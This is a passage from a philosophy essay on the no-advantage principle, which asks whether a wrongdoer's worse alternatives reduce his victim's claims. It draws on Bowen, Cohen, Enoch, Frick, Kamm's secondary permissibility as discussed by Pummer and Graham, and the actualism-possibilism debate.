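In Nozick's example, everyone expects a slave owner to beat his slave again tomorrow. It would be perverse if this expectation weakened the slave's claim not to be beaten. The *no-advantage principle* is the general idea that an agent's own wrongdoing does not weaken other people's claims against him. Lawyers have a similar maxim, that nobody may profit from his own wrong, but philosophers have no standard wording for the principle. They come closest to stating it when they discuss threats, and we can reconstruct two versions from those discussions.

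On the *strict* version, A's past or predicted wrong cannot make B's claim against him weaker than it would be if A had acted permissibly. On the *narrow* version, A may not cite his own wrong to reduce what he owes B. Both versions protect Phil. The strict version bases his claim on a loss of 40, as the duty-based baseline does. The narrow version reaches the same figure because it forbids Knight to use the 10 he was about to inflict, instead of Phil's 100, as the baseline.

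Suppose a man wrongly pushes a woman in front of a car and can then save her only by pulling so hard that he dislocates her shoulder. If he had never pushed her, she would have had a strong claim against his dislocating her shoulder, but now she has hardly any, so the strict version is false. The narrow version can allow the rescue, because he now owes it to her to save her, and he will be accountable for the injury to her shoulder as well as for the push.

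The narrow version doesn't cover worse acts that would have been permissible, such as turning a runaway trolley onto one person to save five, in a case from Pummer's *Contrastive consent and secondary permissibility*. It also restricts only A, so Phil's friends may reason that choking is better than dismemberment and beg Knight to settle for it.

### Claims that the other party could cancel

The simplest argument for the principle is that, without it, claims would give people little protection against wrongdoers. Vince could cancel Lena's claim against him by calling his accomplice, because on the CCA the call reduces the harm of breaking her hand to zero.

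People often cancel claims against themselves, but doing so can give others a new complaint. A lifeguard who breaks his own leg can no longer swim out to anyone, so no swimmer can demand that he do so. But if he broke it on purpose, the swimmers can complain that he made himself unable to help them. On the CCA, Lena loses her claim and gains no such complaint, because the call does not harm her either.

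The argument works best when the agent lowers the baseline deliberately. Knight didn't choose his temper in order to owe Phil less, but Phil is still as poorly protected as Lena. This suggests that the problem is the lack of protection, and that manipulation is only one way of causing it.

Bowen (2022), in *Robust Rights and Harmless Wronging*, develops this idea without giving up the CCA. Most theories of rights, he notes, resemble Thomson's in tying a right's strength to harm, which is a problem when violating the right does no harm. In one of his cases, an airline attendant who dislikes a passenger refuses to let her board, and the plane then crashes and kills everyone on it, so the violation leaves her better off. In another, a hitman shoots his victim while an admirer who has secretly followed him waits to do it if he fails, so the violation leaves the victim no worse off.

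Bowen considers two quick repairs. We could say that the attendant at least inconvenienced the passenger, but the hitman's victim loses nothing that the admirer wouldn't have taken from her. We could instead ask what would have happened under *normal* circumstances. But if assassination agencies started sending out all their hitmen in pairs, a second killer would be normal, and the victim would again have no right against the first. Bowen's more realistic example is a polluting factory. Such factories tend to cluster where land is cheap and there is a river to dump waste in, so if one had not poisoned the neighbours, another normally would have.

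Bowen's own solution compares the victim's situation with what could *easily* have happened. A ball balanced on the tip of a cone is in danger of falling even if it never falls, and Bowen thinks rights should protect people against this kind of danger. On his *Safety Condition*, you have a right that someone act in a certain way only if his not doing so leaves you worse off than you would have been in at least one close possible world where he does. The difference must also be large enough to place him under a duty. The plane could easily have landed safely, and the admirer could easily have stayed at home. If Knight could easily have left Phil alone, we compare Phil's 60 with 100 and get a difference of 40.

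Bowen adds this condition to the theory of rights and leaves the definition of harm unchanged. In one of his cases, someone plays Russian roulette with her sleeping housemate and no bullet is fired. He wants to say that the player violated her housemate's right without harming her, since he doesn't think that merely being at risk is a harm.

The Safety Condition is broader than the no-advantage principle, because it covers accidents and other people's wrongs as well as the agent's own misconduct. But its verdicts depend on which worlds are close. If Knight is so brutal that he would have maimed Phil in every world at all like ours, no close world has Phil at 100, and Phil seems to lose his right. An agent with a bad enough character would then still benefit from it. We could insist that a world in which Knight walks away is always close, since he is free to walk away, but then his freedom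 explains Phil's right better than the closeness of that world does.

### Facts that the agent could change

G. A. Cohen gives the best account of why the agent's freedom matters in *Incentives, Inequality, and Community* (1991). He examines the argument that Britain was right to cut its top rate of income tax from 60 to 40 per cent in 1988, because talented people work harder when they keep more of their pay, which benefits the poor. He asks how this argument would sound if a talented rich person made it to a poor one. To introduce the problem, he first presents a more dramatic argument: children should be with their parents; this kidnapper will return this child only if her parents pay him; so her parents should pay him.

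A friend of the family could offer this argument without embarrassment. The kidnapper ought to be ashamed to offer it, even though the premises and conclusion are the same, because only his own choice makes the second premise true. Anyone who uses an argument may have to show that its premises are true, but someone whose own choice makes a premise true can also be asked to justify making it true. The kidnapper has no answer to this, and Knight has none if Phil asks why the only alternative to choking was dismemberment.

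This doesn't yet prove the no-advantage principle. The parents should pay no matter who gives the argument, so Cohen's point discredits the kidnapper without refuting his reasoning. Someone could likewise say that Phil's claim really is weak, and that Knight merely ought to be ashamed to mention it.

However, the parents' conclusion is about what they should do, and they have to treat the threat as fixed because they can't change it. The kidnapper can change it by deciding to let the child go, so the threat can't limit what he owes them, and nobody infers from the argument that he may keep the money. Cohen makes a similar point about the rich, whose high pay benefits the poor only given a constraint that the rich could remove. Likewise, for Knight, "I would otherwise have dismembered him" describes a decision that he could make differently.

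If control is what matters, the principle should not apply when the agent lacks control. Hanna's man who is turning into the Hulk can't choose to be harmless, so he is entitled to tell the person he locks in the basement what he was about to do. The argument also works better for predicted wrongs than for past ones. Mara's poisoner once controlled whether she was poisoned, but by the time he sells her the antidote, he can no longer undo the poisoning.

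Knight can't rely on his fact because he controls it and can't justify it. Control alone wouldn't disqualify it. A surgeon who says that she will operate on Monday or not at all also makes her own premise true, but she may have a good reason, such as a full list of other patients. Cohen accepts that some people can justify the conduct they cite, and he doesn't object to extra pay for particularly unpleasant work.

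### A discount for bad character

Suppose three men choke three victims, each of whom ends up at 60 instead of 100. The first man would otherwise have left his victim alone, the second would have choked his victim just as badly a minute later, and the third is Knight. On the CCA, only the first did any harm. If compensation is owed only for harm, he alone has to pay, and he can fairly complain that this is only because he was less vicious than the others.

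This is probably the weakest argument for the principle. It concerns fairness between wrongdoers, but the claim belongs to Phil. A state could let Knight pay less and then imprison him longer for his temper. That might satisfy the mild attacker, but it would do nothing for Phil.

Violent people have a reason to settle for the lesser injury even without the discount, though a defender of the discount could cite that incentive in its favor. If we measure from 100, Knight owes compensation for a loss of 40 if he chokes Phil and 90 if he dismembers him, so he owes 50 less for choking him. With the discount, he owes nothing for the choking, which is a much worse incentive.

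### What Knight can say to Phil

Suppose Knight tries to justify himself to Phil by saying that Phil would rather be choked than lose his arms. Phil has to agree, but Enoch (2024), in *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, explains why this agreement doesn't help. Enoch is writing about consent. In his first case, Badguy threatens to beat up Goodguy unless Goodguy pays him. Goodguy agrees and pays, but Badguy has no right to the money. In the second case, Badguy threatens Goodguy, who hires a bodyguard. The same threat causes this payment too, but the bodyguard may keep his fee.

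Enoch explains this by saying that people consent to one thing *rather than* another. Goodguy agreed to pay rather than be beaten, but not to pay rather than keep his money and be left in peace. Which comparison matters depends on what claims he has, and against whom. He has a claim against Badguy to be free of the threat, so Badguy can't rely on consent that Goodguy gave only because of it. He has no such claim against the bodyguard, who can take the threat as given.

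To show that the difference doesn't lie in what Goodguy agrees to do, Enoch imagines that Goodguy gets a text message ordering him to pay a stranger standing nearby, and he hands over the money. His consent is valid if the stranger is an innocent passer-by who knows nothing of the threat, but not if the stranger is Badguy. A passer-by who does know of the threat can easily hold the money until the danger is over and then return it, and Enoch thinks he owes this to Goodguy. If the passer-by is working with Badguy, Goodguy has a claim against him too to be left alone.

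The same reasoning about consent also applies to complaints. Phil prefers choking to dismemberment, but he has a claim against Knight to suffer neither, so Knight has to justify the choking by comparison with leaving him alone. Where the threat is a bus, Phil has no claim against Knight that the bus not be there. Vince and his accomplice are working together, so neither can treat the other's readiness to hurt Lena as a background fact.

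This argument seems the strongest of the four because it shows which comparison to use as well as which to reject. It yields the same baseline as asking how the victim would have fared if the agent had respected her claim. Using the victim's entitlements to defend her claim is not circular, because we already know that Phil has a claim not to be choked. The question was how strong that claim is when Knight has something worse in mind, and we can answer it by comparing Phil's situation with one in which Knight respects the claim.

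However, the argument protects Phil only against Knight's own wrongs and those of his associates. Bowen's hitman isn't working with the admirer who follows him and may not know that the admirer exists. The hitman could say that the admirer is as much a part of the background for him as Badguy's threat is for the bodyguard. To explain why the hitman has still infringed a serious claim, we need something like the Safety Condition, or the causal accounts of harm, on which it matters only that he fired the bullet.

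### Acts that wrong someone whatever the alternatives

Perhaps Phil needs no special principle. If some kinds of treatment wrong people regardless of what else the agent might have done, Knight's other plans were never relevant. Frick defends a view of this kind in *Dilemmas, Luck, and the Two Faces of Morality*. He separates the question of whether the agent acted well or badly from the question of whether the agent *wronged* anyone, and if so how seriously. Philosophers tend to treat these as one question.

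Frick begins with a case about luck. Lara and Ursula drive home equally drunk, each with a 2 per cent chance of killing someone. Lara gets home safely, but Ursula kills a child. Rita is much drunker and has a 40 per cent chance of killing someone, but she also gets home safely. Philosophers disagree about whether Ursula is more to blame than Lara, but Frick thinks it obvious that Ursula has wronged someone far more seriously than Lara has, and arguably more seriously than Rita has. How badly a person has been wronged depends largely on what happened to her, and much less on what might have.

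Frick asks what wronging is to find out whether it also depends on the agent's alternatives. In an example from Feinberg, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin and burns the owner's furniture to stay alive. He infringes the owner's property rights and should pay for the furniture, but it would be odd for him to beg forgiveness. By contrast, someone who pushes a large man off a bridge to stop a trolley from killing five people wrongs him. Frick thinks this remains true even if the number of people saved is so large that pushing him is permissible. Thomson has to deny this, because she holds that permissible acts never wrong anyone.

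According to Frick, you wrong someone if you infringe a right of hers and she could permissibly and rationally have refused her assent. The cabin's owner couldn't permissibly have refused and left the hiker to freeze. The large man could permissibly have refused to give up his life, because people may give their own lives extra weight and because, Frick believes, there is a limit to the sacrifices morality can require of anyone, however much good they would do. Beyond that limit, a person may refuse, whatever the alternatives. If a politician tortures an innocent child to save a city, he may be doing the right thing, but he wrongs the child and has reason to feel guilty towards her.

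The word "rationally" is there because of a case Frick takes from Tom Dougherty. A woman is falling asleep in an important meeting and will be in serious trouble with her boss if she does. A colleague kicks her under the table to wake her. She could permissibly have refused to be kicked, but refusing would have been foolish, since the kick was for her own good. Frick concludes that her colleague didn't wrong her.

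This creates a difficulty with Knight. Phil will lose his arms if he refuses to be choked, so it would be irrational for him to refuse, and by the same reasoning Knight doesn't wrong him. Frick also accepts that anyone who impermissibly infringes a right wrongs its holder, which gives the correct verdict, because Knight acted impermissibly. But the two tests then give conflicting results, and we need a reason to ignore the first test. The natural repair is to ask whether Phil could rationally have refused if refusing had led Knight to leave him alone, and of course he could. But refusing would not really have had that effect, and we are entitled to imagine otherwise only if Knight's further plans don't count in his favour, which is the no-advantage principle again.

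Frick's claim about extreme acts doesn't avoid the problem. He accepts that killing someone need not wrong her if she is in unbearable agony, can't communicate, and would otherwise suffer for months before dying. So even with killing, it can matter that the alternative is worse for the *same* person, as it is for Phil. For lesser injuries, Frick thinks alternatives often matter. Someone who caused you to lose a little finger would wrong you if they did it to save another person's little finger, but not if it was the only way to save a hundred lives. Most of what people sue each other for is well below Frick's upper limit, and a broken hand probably is too.

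His account is still valuable because it separates Phil's complaint from the verdict on Knight's choice. On his account, an agent can wrong someone even by choosing the best option he has.

### If only outcomes matter

A consequentialist, who judges acts solely by how good their outcomes are, may think this effort is misplaced. If all that matters is how well off each option would have left the victim, as Norcross holds, there is no further fact about how strong Phil's claim was. If we want a rule about who pays whom, we should adopt the one with the best results. That may well be the no-advantage principle, since a legal system that let attackers escape liability by recruiting accomplices would encourage them to recruit more.

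That is a real reason, but it applies only if people respond to the rule. Suppose Knight loses his temper once, in private, and nobody else will ever learn how the case was settled. The consequentialist then has no objection to the discount itself, yet Phil's complaint seems as good as before.

Consequentialists also disagree about whether an agent's future wrongs affect what he ought to do now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) explains the dispute with the case of Professor Procrastinate, who has been asked to comment on a student's paper. If she agrees and does it, the student will get a first-rate job. If she declines, he will find someone less helpful and get a second-rate one. She could easily do the work, but if she agrees she will keep putting it off, and he will get no job. *Actualists* think she should decline, because agreeing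 would actually lead to a worse outcome. *Possibilists* think she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best thing she can do.

We can give Knight a similar choice. At noon he can either choke Phil or wait, and if he waits, he will freely dismember him at one o'clock. Waiting would turn out worse for Phil, so a simple actualist has to say that Knight ought to choke him. A possibilist says that he ought to wait at noon and then go home. Travis Timmerman and Yishai Cohen object that actualism lets agents avoid incurring moral obligations. On this view, Procrastinate escapes a duty through laziness, and Knight's brutality even makes an assault his duty.

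Actualism is more plausible as advice. Procrastinate's student would certainly want her to decline. But even actualists can accept the no-advantage principle if they distinguish what Knight ought to do at noon, given what he will do at one, from what Phil can demand of him. Phil can demand that Knight not harm him at either time, because Knight is able to comply.

The legal theorist Leo Katz also reaches a divided verdict. *Preempting Oneself* (Katz 1999) starts with Arthur MacArthur, an army captain in New Orleans who was offered a large bribe. He reported it and asked for a transfer, because the people bribing him were getting close to an amount he would accept. Katz imagines that the army refuses and that MacArthur commits a minor offence so that it will transfer him as punishment, and asks whether he has acted wrongly.

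Katz compares three lives. Saint once tortured a child but later saved ten people at terrible risk to himself. Bystander did neither. Revolutionary learned that he would get the chance to save ten people only if he first tortured a child, and he did both. Katz thinks Saint's record could be better overall than Bystander's. Revolutionary's is no worse than Saint's, so it could be better than Bystander's too. Yet Revolutionary should not have tortured the child, since nobody may torture one person to save others. So an act can be wrong even if the agent's moral record would be better for doing it. Katz concludes that MacArthur probably shouldn't commit the offence, even though his record would be better if he did.

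This fits the no-advantage principle but doesn't establish it. Katz relies on a ban on harming one person to spare *others*, while Knight's choking spares Phil himself. That ban is much less clear when only one person is involved. Frick notes that if a villain forces you either to torture a child or to torture and then kill her, even someone who never allows torture for the sake of other people might permit the torture alone. Knight can't use this excuse because no villain is forcing him to choose, so the argument from control is still necessary.

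### When the person complaining has done wrong

Several legal and moral doctrines also count a person's wrongdoing against him, but they weaken his claims against others. Under the *clean hands* defence, which Herstein (2011) examines in *A Normative Theory of the Clean Hands Defense*, a court may refuse to help a plaintiff who acted wrongly in the matter he is suing about. Suppose a man hides his property from his creditors by transferring it to a friend, who promises to return it later and then refuses. Some courts have turned such plaintiffs away because they took part in a fraud. Others have helped them, reasoning that the fraud on the creditors is separate from the agreement between the friends.

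Clean hands concerns the man's claim against his friend, whereas the no-advantage principle concerns his creditors' claims against him and implies that hiding the property can't reduce what he owes them. The same fraud may count against him under both principles, but a court could accept either without the other.

The *tu quoque* ("you too"), the moral counterpart of clean hands, is the thought that wrongdoers are in no position to condemn others for similar or connected wrongs. Cohen's example is an employee who takes small sums from the petty cash and is unmoved when a boss who routinely evades tax tells him off. Herstein argues that both doctrines are about *standing*. They reduce the force of the complaint without making it false, so the employee still shouldn't have taken the money. In his view clean hands also punishes the plaintiff, although courts usually say they are protecting their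 own integrity. People can sometimes regain standing by reforming. An Indiana court held that a couple who had stopped running illegal businesses from their home had clean hands again. But stopping doesn't discharge a debt to a victim, so Knight owes Phil for the crushed windpipe even if he never loses his temper again.

The no-advantage principle doesn't protect Phil from the effects of his own misconduct. If he has choked people himself, he may have lost the standing to condemn Knight. Saul Smilansky, whom Herstein discusses in a note, is troubled by this because if it is wrong to treat someone in a certain way, that person seems to have grounds for complaint whatever he has done himself. Phil probably keeps his claims not to be choked and to be compensated, and loses only the standing to condemn Knight's violence.

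## When a worse alternative justifies a lesser harm

Knight can't defend the choking by saying that he would otherwise have dismembered Phil. But people sometimes justify a harm, without seeming perverse, by pointing to a worse one they could have inflicted instead. The philosopher Frances Kamm drew attention to such cases in the 1990s. Comparing them with Knight's case helps show what a worse alternative must be like to justify a lesser harm.

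### Three trolley cases

Pummer presents Kamm's puzzle in three versions. In each, a runaway trolley is about to kill five innocent strangers, and an equally innocent man, whom we can call Ned, is nearby. In *Turn*, you can divert the trolley onto another track, where it will kill Ned. In *Hurl*, you can stop it only by throwing Ned in front of it, which will permanently paralyse him from the waist down. In *TurnHurl*, you can do either. Most people find four verdicts plausible:

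1. In Turn, you may turn the trolley onto Ned.
2. In Hurl, you may not throw Ned at the trolley.
3. In TurnHurl, you may not turn the trolley onto Ned.
4. In TurnHurl, you may throw Ned at the trolley.

Philosophers usually explain the first two verdicts by saying that turning the trolley kills Ned as a side effect, whereas throwing him uses his body as a brake. Turning the trolley would have saved the five just as well if the other track had been empty. Many philosophers think harming someone as a means is much harder to justify than harming them as a side effect, so that saving five lives can justify Ned's death in Turn but not his paralysis in Hurl.

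The puzzle is that both verdicts reverse in TurnHurl, where both options are available, even though throwing Ned does the same to him as in Hurl and turning the trolley does the same to him as in Turn. Kamm calls throwing him *secondarily permissible*, because it replaces a more harmful act that would have been permissible on its own. Suppose Ned's wellbeing is 100 if you leave him alone, 50 if he is paralysed and 0 if he dies. You were entitled to leave him at 0, so it would be strange if he could complain that you left him at 50.

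### What makes the lesser harm permissible

Kamm's principle says that you may do something otherwise forbidden as a substitute for something permissible, if this is best for the person you harm. Taken literally, the principle conflicts with the third verdict, because it presupposes that you may turn the trolley in TurnHurl. Killing Ned does needless damage if you can save the five by paralysing him.

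We could say instead that turning the trolley *would* be permissible if you couldn't throw him. Pummer credits Peter Graham, who discussed the puzzle in *"Secondary Permissibility" and the Ethics of Harming* (2021), with a counterexample to this version. Suppose you can save the five either by killing Ned as a means or by paralysing him as a means. Ned would consent to being killed if, and only if, there were no other way to save them, so killing him would be permissible if you couldn't paralyse him. Paralysing him harms him less, so by this explanation you may paralyse him. But because there is another way to save them, he consents to neither act, and both use his body. The fact that he would consent to being killed if you couldn't paralyse him doesn't make it permissible to paralyse him.

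Graham's own explanation, which Pummer restates in simplified form, uses two conditions on harming people for the sake of some good:

- *Proportionality*: the harm is not too great, considering only the good it achieves and the causal relation between the two.
- *Necessity*: no less harmful act would achieve the same good, leaving aside acts that are impermissible because they fail Proportionality.

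Turning the trolley satisfies Proportionality, but throwing Ned doesn't. Under the explanation's exception, failing Proportionality doesn't make an act impermissible if another available act would achieve the same good, harm the victim more and satisfy Proportionality. In TurnHurl the exception covers throwing Ned, so you may throw him. Turning the trolley then fails Necessity, because throwing Ned would save the five with less harm, so you may not turn it. The exception doesn't apply in the counterexample, because killing Ned as a means fails Proportionality whatever he would have agreed to in other circumstances.

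### Whether Ned has a say

Pummer thinks this explanation leaves out Ned's authority over his own body. In his view, you may throw Ned only if Ned gives the kind of *contrastive consent* that Enoch discusses. Ned might tell you not to harm him at all, but to throw him if you are going to harm him anyway. He would then be giving up only his right that you not throw him *rather than* turn the trolley, without agreeing to be thrown.

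Pummer compares this with a host who tells you to stay out of his house, but to take off your shoes if you are going to come in anyway. If you come in barefoot, you have still entered without permission, and keeping your shoes on gives him a further complaint. This differs from conditional consent, under which you would be welcome if you took off your shoes.

According to Pummer, Ned normally has a stronger protection against your using him as a means than against your killing him as a side effect. His contrastive consent removes this difference, so saving five lives, which is enough to justify killing him as a side effect, is also enough to justify throwing him. If he refuses even contrastive consent, the stronger protection remains and you may not throw him. Turning the trolley is then the only acceptable way to save the five, so you may turn it, even though this kills him.

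That result is harsh for Ned. Pummer admits that some people will think you may throw him even if he refuses, but suggests they overlook how unusual his refusal would be. If Ned is unconscious, Pummer thinks it is enough that he would have given contrastive consent if he could.

Graham (2023), in *Is Contrastive Consent Necessary for Secondary Permissibility?*, replies that people don't say things like "you may not do either, but you may do this rather than that". Ned might well say that you must not harm him, but that if you do, you should throw him. Graham regards this as a command, and doesn't think it is necessary. If you know that Ned would rather be paralysed than dead, you may throw him without his saying anything. If he has no preference, you should still choose the smaller harm. At most, throwing him requires that he not actively prefer death. Even if he did prefer it, he couldn't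 make it permissible for you to kill him when throwing him would only break his arm.

Graham also denies that harming someone as a means is morally worse than harming him as a side effect. Suppose you could prevent a stranger's broken toe either by killing one person by turning a trolley onto him or by killing another by throwing him at it. Both acts would be outrageous, and Graham doesn't think a conscientious person would be any more inclined to turn the trolley than to throw the person. If throwing the second person would only paralyse him, throwing him would clearly be the lesser wrong.

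Pummer could answer that the comparison matters only when turning the trolley is proportionate, as it is when five lives are at stake. So Graham imagines two buttons, either of which is certain to save five people. Each will probably just stop the trolley, but there is the same tiny chance that the first will instead turn it onto one person, killing him, and that the second will instead throw someone else at it, paralysing him. Surely you should press the second. But if paralysing someone as a means were the greater wrong, you should press the first. Graham concludes that some causal routes to a good outcome are permissible and others aren't, but that this isn't because harming people as a means is a weightier wrong.

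This argument is persuasive against Pummer's explanation, although it doesn't settle how much say Ned should have over the use of his body. Pummer accepts that Ned's refusal doesn't matter in one kind of case. A trolley is about to kill ten people. Turning it would save them but kill Ned and a woman called Bea, while throwing Ned would save them and only paralyse him. Ned refuses contrastive consent. Pummer thinks you may throw him anyway, because if the choice were up to Ned, he would have a *contrastive duty*, a duty to do one thing rather than another. He would have to choose paralysis rather than both deaths, because paralysis is no worse for him than dying and it spares Bea.

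Pummer's explanation also applies where turning the trolley would kill Ned and save five people, while throwing him would paralyse him and save six. Ned would again have a contrastive duty to choose the second option over the first, because it is better for him and saves another life. But suppose turning the trolley would paralyse him and save five, while throwing him would kill him and save six. Ned needn't die rather than lose the use of his legs to save one more stranger. If he refuses, you may not throw him.

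### What you would otherwise have done

Kamm thought secondary permissibility depends on what the agent or others *could* do. Pummer thinks it may also depend on what they *would* do, a suggestion he owes to Kerah Gordon-Solmon. Suppose that in TurnHurl you would never turn the trolley, so Ned would be unharmed if you didn't throw him. He has agreed to be thrown rather than killed, but not rather than left alone, so his contrastive consent arguably doesn't make it permissible to throw him.

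Pummer supports this limit with a case in which you can save the five by turning the trolley onto either of two people or by throwing either of them. One gives contrastive consent and the other refuses. Without the limit, the one who consents could be oddly penalized for it, because throwing that person might be the only permissible way to save the five, even if you would otherwise have turned the trolley onto the one who refused.

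With the limit, someone who is prepared to kill Ned may paralyse him, while someone who would otherwise leave him alone may not. This looks uncomfortably like the discount that Knight wants, but an agent who appeals to what he would otherwise have done here isn't relying on his own wrongdoing. Killing Ned to save five people would have been permissible if there had been no less harmful way to save them, so being prepared to turn the trolley isn't a vice.

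A worse alternative doesn't always justify a lesser harm, even when the alternative is permissible. Pummer adapts an example from Derek Parfit in which a boulder is about to crush both your arms. I could save either one arm or both by making the same great sacrifice. The sacrifice is so great that it is permissible to save neither. It would still be wrong to save only one, even if you agree that I may save one rather than none, because I have no reason to leave your other arm under the boulder.

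### An objection to the substitution

Kamm's principle is attractive partly because Ned seems no worse off than he would otherwise permissibly have been. In *Against substitutive harm* (2016), Schwartz denies this and concludes that harms of this kind are morally no different from the ordinary cases of harming people as a means that Kamm and others reject.

The four verdicts suggest one argument for Schwartz's premise. By the third verdict, you may not turn the trolley once you can throw Ned. That leaves throwing him or doing nothing, and throwing him leaves him 50 worse off than doing nothing would. He gains 50 only if we compare his paralysis with a death you were not permitted to cause. The principle therefore seems to rule out the option it uses as its baseline.

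A defender can answer that turning the trolley is impermissible in TurnHurl only because it harms Ned more than throwing him does, and he can hardly complain about that if you throw him. So we should ask whether the worse act would have been justified if the less harmful one had been unavailable, and in TurnHurl it would have been. The duty-based baseline needs a similar qualification if we want to use it here, since W(*d*) would have to be Ned's score after an act that is permissible only when nothing better is available.

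Øverland raises a different objection in *Why Kamm's Principle of Secondary Permissibility Cannot Save the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2015). The doctrine of double effect holds, roughly, that causing a death as a side effect can be permissible when causing it intentionally or as a means would be wrong. The doctrine may imply that you can kill several people as a side effect but can't kill fewer of them as a means, which seems absurd. Some of its supporters use Kamm's principle to avoid this result. Øverland argues that the principle fails in some of these cases and permits killings that go against the spirit of the doctrine. This is a problem for anyone who wants to combine the two ideas, but one can accept the four verdicts without accepting double effect.

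### Why Knight gets only a contrastive duty

Dismembering Phil would be unjustified even if Knight had no gentler way to hurt him. It achieves nothing that could justify the harm, so it fails Proportionality. The exception that covers throwing Ned therefore doesn't apply to the choking. Graham and Pummer disagree about Ned's consent, but on both accounts a worse act can help to justify a lesser harm only if the worse act itself satisfies Proportionality.

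In Pummer's example, a man is going to kill a woman for no good reason and is deciding whether to freeze her or burn her. If she says nothing and one method is much worse, he has a contrastive duty to use the other. If she tells him not to kill her, but to freeze her if he is going to do it anyway, he has a duty to freeze her rather than burn her, even if freezing harms her much more. He still has no right to freeze her, because her contrastive consent leaves her right to life in place. Contrastive consent can make one of two acts permissible only if the other would have been permissible without it.

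Knight's position is the same. Since dismemberment is far worse for Phil than choking, Knight has a contrastive duty to choke him rather than dismember him, and he complies with that duty when he chokes him. But he also breaches an ordinary duty to do neither. If Phil begs Knight to choke him rather than pull off his arms, Phil gives up at most his complaint about being choked rather than dismembered. The contrastive duty explains why Knight would owe Phil more for dismembering him, but not why he should owe less than full compensation for choking him.

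Contrastive duties can seem to imply a duty to do wrong. A murderer ought to kill his victim gently rather than brutally. On one reading, this means that if he is going to kill her, he has a duty to do it gently. He is going to kill her, so it seems to follow that he has a duty to kill her gently, and therefore a duty to kill her, which can't be right. Pummer avoids this inference by interpreting the duty as one to bring it about that, if he kills her, he does so gently. The murderer can comply with this duty by not killing her, just as Knight could have complied with both his duties by going home.

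Pummer's variations also show that the justification depends on the good at stake rather than the size of the harms. In the case of Ned and Bea, suppose the trolley isn't about to hit anyone. Turning it would still kill them both, and throwing Ned would only paralyse him. If the choice were up to Ned, he would still have a duty to choose his own paralysis over both deaths. But you may not throw him, because without anyone to save, you have no justification for doing either.

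Knight's character doesn't affect his case either. Suppose he is at the switch in TurnHurl, would otherwise turn the trolley, and is delighted to have an excuse to paralyse Phil. His delight is repulsive, but if the fourth verdict is correct and permissibility doesn't depend on his motives, he may throw Phil. He has no such excuse in the original case because dismemberment is forbidden.

### What to do if you will do worse later

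The choice is harder when the worse act is in the future. For example, Knight will freely dismember Phil at one o'clock unless he chokes Phil at noon. Actualists and possibilists disagree about whether such a prediction affects what Knight ought to do.

In Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's version of the Procrastinate case, which Katz quotes, the professor has to decide whether to review a book. He would again keep putting the work off if he accepted. We can give the outcomes scores:

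| What Procrastinate does | Value of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Accepts and writes the review | 10 |
| Declines | 5 |
| Accepts and doesn't write it | 0 |

On the simple version of actualism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, choices are judged by what would actually follow them. Accepting would lead to 0 and declining to 5, so Procrastinate should accept only if he would write the review. Possibilists look for the best series of acts he can perform over the rest of his life, which is worth 10 and begins with accepting.

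Both sides agree that Procrastinate *can* write the review, but they disagree about whether accepting and writing should count as an option, given that he won't write. The actualist holds fixed what Procrastinate would actually do later, much as the CCA holds Knight's temper fixed when determining W(*b*). The possibilist assumes that Procrastinate acts well throughout, as the agent does in the duty-based baseline.

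Cohen and Timmerman, in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, object that actualism lets bad character cancel duties. They also point out that it can require people to do terrible things. If someone would otherwise murder six people, actualism may imply that he ought to murder five, even though he could murder nobody. On widely accepted views about blame, he then seems immune from moral criticism for the five murders, because he did what he ought to have done. By the same reasoning, Knight could choke Phil at noon and be immune from moral criticism.

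Possibilists have to explain cases of foreseeable disaster. In another of Cohen and Timmerman's examples, Alice can accept an invitation to her ex-partner's wedding, stay sober and be pleasant to everyone, which would be the best outcome. But if she goes, she will get drunk, drive home and kill three pedestrians, and nothing she resolves beforehand will prevent this. Possibilism still implies that she ought to accept, however many people she would kill, because accepting is part of the best thing she can do.

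Possibilists reply by distinguishing two kinds of obligation. Alice has an unconditional obligation to go and stay sober, and therefore to go. But given that she would drink if she went, she has a conditional obligation to stay at home. Pummer's treatment of the gentle murderer is similar, since he interprets such conditional duties as contrastive. On this reading, Alice must stay at home rather than go and drink, just as Knight must choke Phil rather than dismember him. Possibilists can therefore hold that Alice must choose the second-best option over the worst, while still holding that she must choose the best.

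But Alice and Knight differ in an important way. Staying at home is harmless enough unless Alice has promised to attend, so it is easy to tell her simply to stay at home. Choking Phil, however, is an assault. The possibilist's refusal to make the second-best option an unconditional duty is much easier to accept when that option wrongs someone.

Possibilism can also be too lenient towards people with bad characters. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Andy, who can give money to charity tomorrow whether he reads philosophy or plays video games this evening, but will give only if he reads. Since he *can* play games and still give, possibilism permits him to play. Similarly, if Knight can leave Phil alone tomorrow without help, possibilism permits him to skip tonight's anger management class, even if only the class would prevent the attack. Actualism sensibly implies that he ought to go. So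 ignoring predictions about our own misconduct also has drawbacks, especially when a harmless precaution would prevent it.

### Views between the two

Jackson and Pargetter accept both verdicts about Procrastinate by relating each to a set of options. He ought to accept and write the review, given all the courses of action open to him, but he ought to decline if the only question is whether to accept. They therefore reject the principle that anyone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them. Their view implies that Knight, at noon, ought to leave Phil alone for the whole afternoon, but ought to choke him if the only question is what to do at noon.

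Knight can't comply with both requirements, but he can avoid violating either by leaving Phil alone all afternoon. If he did, waiting would not lead to dismemberment, so he would have had no duty to choke Phil at noon. This is why Jackson and Pargetter treat the duty concerning the whole afternoon as overriding. Critics object that the theory doesn't make clear which requirement Knight should act on, but for Phil's purposes the overriding one is surely what matters.

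*Securitists* ask what the agent can settle now. Suppose Knight would go home at one if he firmly resolved at noon to do so. Leaving Phil alone is then *securable*, and Knight ought to make that resolution. He can't defend choking Phil by saying that he wasn't going to resolve to go home. But if he would dismember Phil at one whatever he resolved at noon, leaving Phil alone all afternoon isn't securable, and securitism implies that he ought to choke Phil.

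Securitism seems better than simple actualism because it denies the excuse to anyone who could prevent the later wrong by deciding now. But it still excuses the people with the worst tempers, so Cohen and Timmerman raise the same objections against it as against actualism. Knight will still be able to leave Phil alone at one o'clock, and it isn't obvious why his inability to ensure an hour earlier that he will do so should count in his favour.

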